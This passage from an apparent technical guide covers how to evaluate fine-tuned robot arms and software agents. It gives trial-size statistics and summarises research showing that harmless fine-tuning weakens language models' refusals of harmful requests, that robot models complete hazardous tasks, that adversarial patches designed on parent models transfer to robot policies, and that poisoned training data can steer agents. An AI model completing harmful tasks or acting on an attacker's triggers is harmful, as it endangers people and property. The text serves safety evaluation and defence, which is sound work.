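| What to test | Dish-sorting arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | The second kitchen, with new starting positions | New requests with the current tools |
| Unseen shifts | A lamp, a camera position and mugs absent from the tuning data | Renamed tools and errors absent from the tuning data |
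| Old tasks | Jobs from the first kitchen, some under changed lighting | Jobs the agent did before tuning, some with changed tools |
| Safety behaviour | Harmless and hazardous versions of the same movement | Harmful requests and similar harmless ones |

Tests of the old tasks should include some changed conditions, because Ruiz and colleagues found that a model can keep its old skills in the standard scenes and lose them under shift. The builder should report results for each kind of shift separately. Both versions should start from the same positions, and the builder should alternate between them so that a change in daylight doesn't favour one. If possible, the person who scores the trials shouldn't know which version is running.

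Ten trials per version are too few for most comparisons. When Cowling tested the same policy twice, the two results differed by an average of two successes in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from success rate $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. For a drop from 70% to 50%, that is about 90. Testing both versions in familiar conditions, under unseen shifts and on old tasks would then take 540 trials. Cowling scored 1,340 trials in 17 days, and at that pace the plan would take about a week, before any safety tests. A severe failure shows up much sooner. The van described earlier needed only two trips to show that its locally tuned model was unfit for release.

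Rare hazards take more trials to detect. If the arm does nothing dangerous in $n$ trials, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Thirty trials without a dangerous action therefore can't rule out a rate of about one in ten.

### Does harmless tuning weaken safety behaviour?

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later tuning can weaken this behavior even if every new example is harmless. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tuned five models on ordinary web or coding tasks. The table shows how often the agents completed or refused harmful tasks before and after tuning.

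| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful coding tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
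| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after tuning, but for more than one reason. Tuning made the agents better at ordinary web tasks, and the same skills help them complete harmful ones. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more web requests after tuning, so greater skill probably explains their higher completion rates. Llama's refusals fell sharply, as did Gemini's in coding. The size of Llama's drop is uncertain, because in another test in the paper the tuned web agent had a 76.2% completion rate and no refusals.

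Hahm and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the model's weights. Llama's refusals nearly always began with "I cannot" or "I can't", and fine-tuning made these openings much less likely. Forcing every answer to begin with "I can't" made the web agent refuse all the harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Their method, PING, therefore has a language model suggest openings, scores each on both harmful and harmless tasks, and uses the best to generate more. The chosen openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points in web tasks and 44.6 in coding, while performance on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8%.

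The loss of safety also depends on the tuning data. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary harmless examples barely changed its safety score, from 1.01 to 1.00. Training on rewritten versions that the model was more likely to refuse reduced safety more, even though the answers were still harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after tuning two models on school mathematics with LoRA, so training few weights does not guarantee safety. Its method protects the internal features involved in refusing, and it preserved much more of the safety behaviour with competitive results in mathematics.

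Refusals can also weaken without any tuning, so freezing the model doesn't guarantee that they will carry over to an agent. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that giving models tools raised the rate at which they failed to refuse harmful requests by 5.7 points on average. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked models either to answer a harmful request in words or to point to something in an image. Refusal rates were 31 to 59 points lower when the model had to point. To measure the effect of tuning, a builder should therefore use the same tools and output format before and after tuning.

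### Robots that cannot refuse

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that outputs only movements cannot refuse an instruction in words. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that robot training had also made it harder to use the model's internal features to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested whether tuning on safe tasks makes robots more dangerous. They built pairs of simulated tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in risk, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As training raised success on the safe tasks, it also raised success on the hazardous ones. By the end, π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones.

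Counting only completed tasks underestimates the danger, since a robot arm can fail at a hazardous task simply by dropping the object. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted how often the robot reached a point where harm was imminent. With π0 controlling the robot, this happened in 61% of hazardous trials.

The robots learned a movement and used it whenever an instruction called for it. These results don't show that tuning erased an earlier ability to refuse. The experiment also didn't compare frozen and jointly trained encoders, so a frozen encoder might have the same problem.

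Adding examples of stopping helped a lot. The researchers generated demonstrations in which the arm receives a hazardous instruction, begins to approach and then returns to a safe position, and mixed them in equal parts with the safe demonstrations. The last two columns show results on a real arm with harmless stand-ins for the hazards, such as a soft dummy in place of a baby.

| Training of π0 | Simulation, safe tasks | Simulation, hazardous tasks | Real arm, safe tasks | Real arm, hazardous tasks |
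|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe tasks and stopping | 36% | 4% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the remaining failures in simulation were in pairs where the safe and hazardous instructions looked alike. This suggests that the robots had partly learned to recognise certain words or objects, which may not help with an unfamiliar hazard.

Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model that could stop the arm. Averaged over seven categories, it caught 77% of the hazards and wrongly flagged 10% of safe tasks, but it missed every case of property damage. Fine-tuning the robot's model can't weaken such a monitor, because the monitor has its own weights, but the builder still has to check that it suits the robot's new tasks.

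### Shared weaknesses and corrupted data

If many robots use the same public encoder, an attacker can study it without access to any of the robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) showed that one visual disturbance can affect several VLAs through features they share.

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an attack still works after robot training. They designed disturbances using only the public vision-language model each VLA was built from, and compared them with random disturbances of the same size. The table shows average success on LIBERO.

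| VLA | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Disturbance designed on the parent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

The attack clearly transferred to OpenVLA and UniVLA, and the vision encoder seems to affect how well it transfers. OpenVLA's success rate was 43.8% under a disturbance designed on a model with the same language part but a different vision encoder. It was 48.7% under one designed on a less closely related model, about the same as under a random disturbance.

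The attack had almost no effect on π0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest that extensive retraining had moved its features away from those of the parent model. But the small corrections π0.5 makes during flow matching may also smooth out disturbances, which could explain why random ones hardly affected it either. Retraining the vision encoder does not always prevent the attack, which still worked on OpenVLA even though robot training had updated its encoder.

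The evidence that tuning the encoder protects against transferred attacks is weak. A direct test would compare frozen and tuned versions of one agent, with the same policy head, under the same disturbances. Tuning also leaves the agent exposed to attacks designed on models other than its parent. A disturbance designed on OpenVLA lowered π0.5's success rate to 82.9%, further than any designed on π0.5's own parent model.

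Sharing an encoder lets defenders use one set of test images for every agent built on it. Pang and colleagues propose this, though they did not test any defence. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence against disturbances that affect how a model represents the robot itself, and states that the defence can't stop every attack.

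Fine-tuning adds a security risk because someone may have tampered with the training data. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) cites research in which corrupted training data led VLAs to act harmfully or as an attacker chose. Freezing the encoder doesn't remove this risk, since the policy head still learns from the same demonstrations. Joint fine-tuning extends the risk to the encoder, and so to any other module that uses the tuned features, but it is unclear how much danger this adds.

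Ordinary tests may miss harmful behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The builder can lower the risk by recording where each demonstration came from, limiting who can add new ones, and keeping the last tested version ready to restore. This is harder for an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because new training data may reach the model before anyone has checked it.
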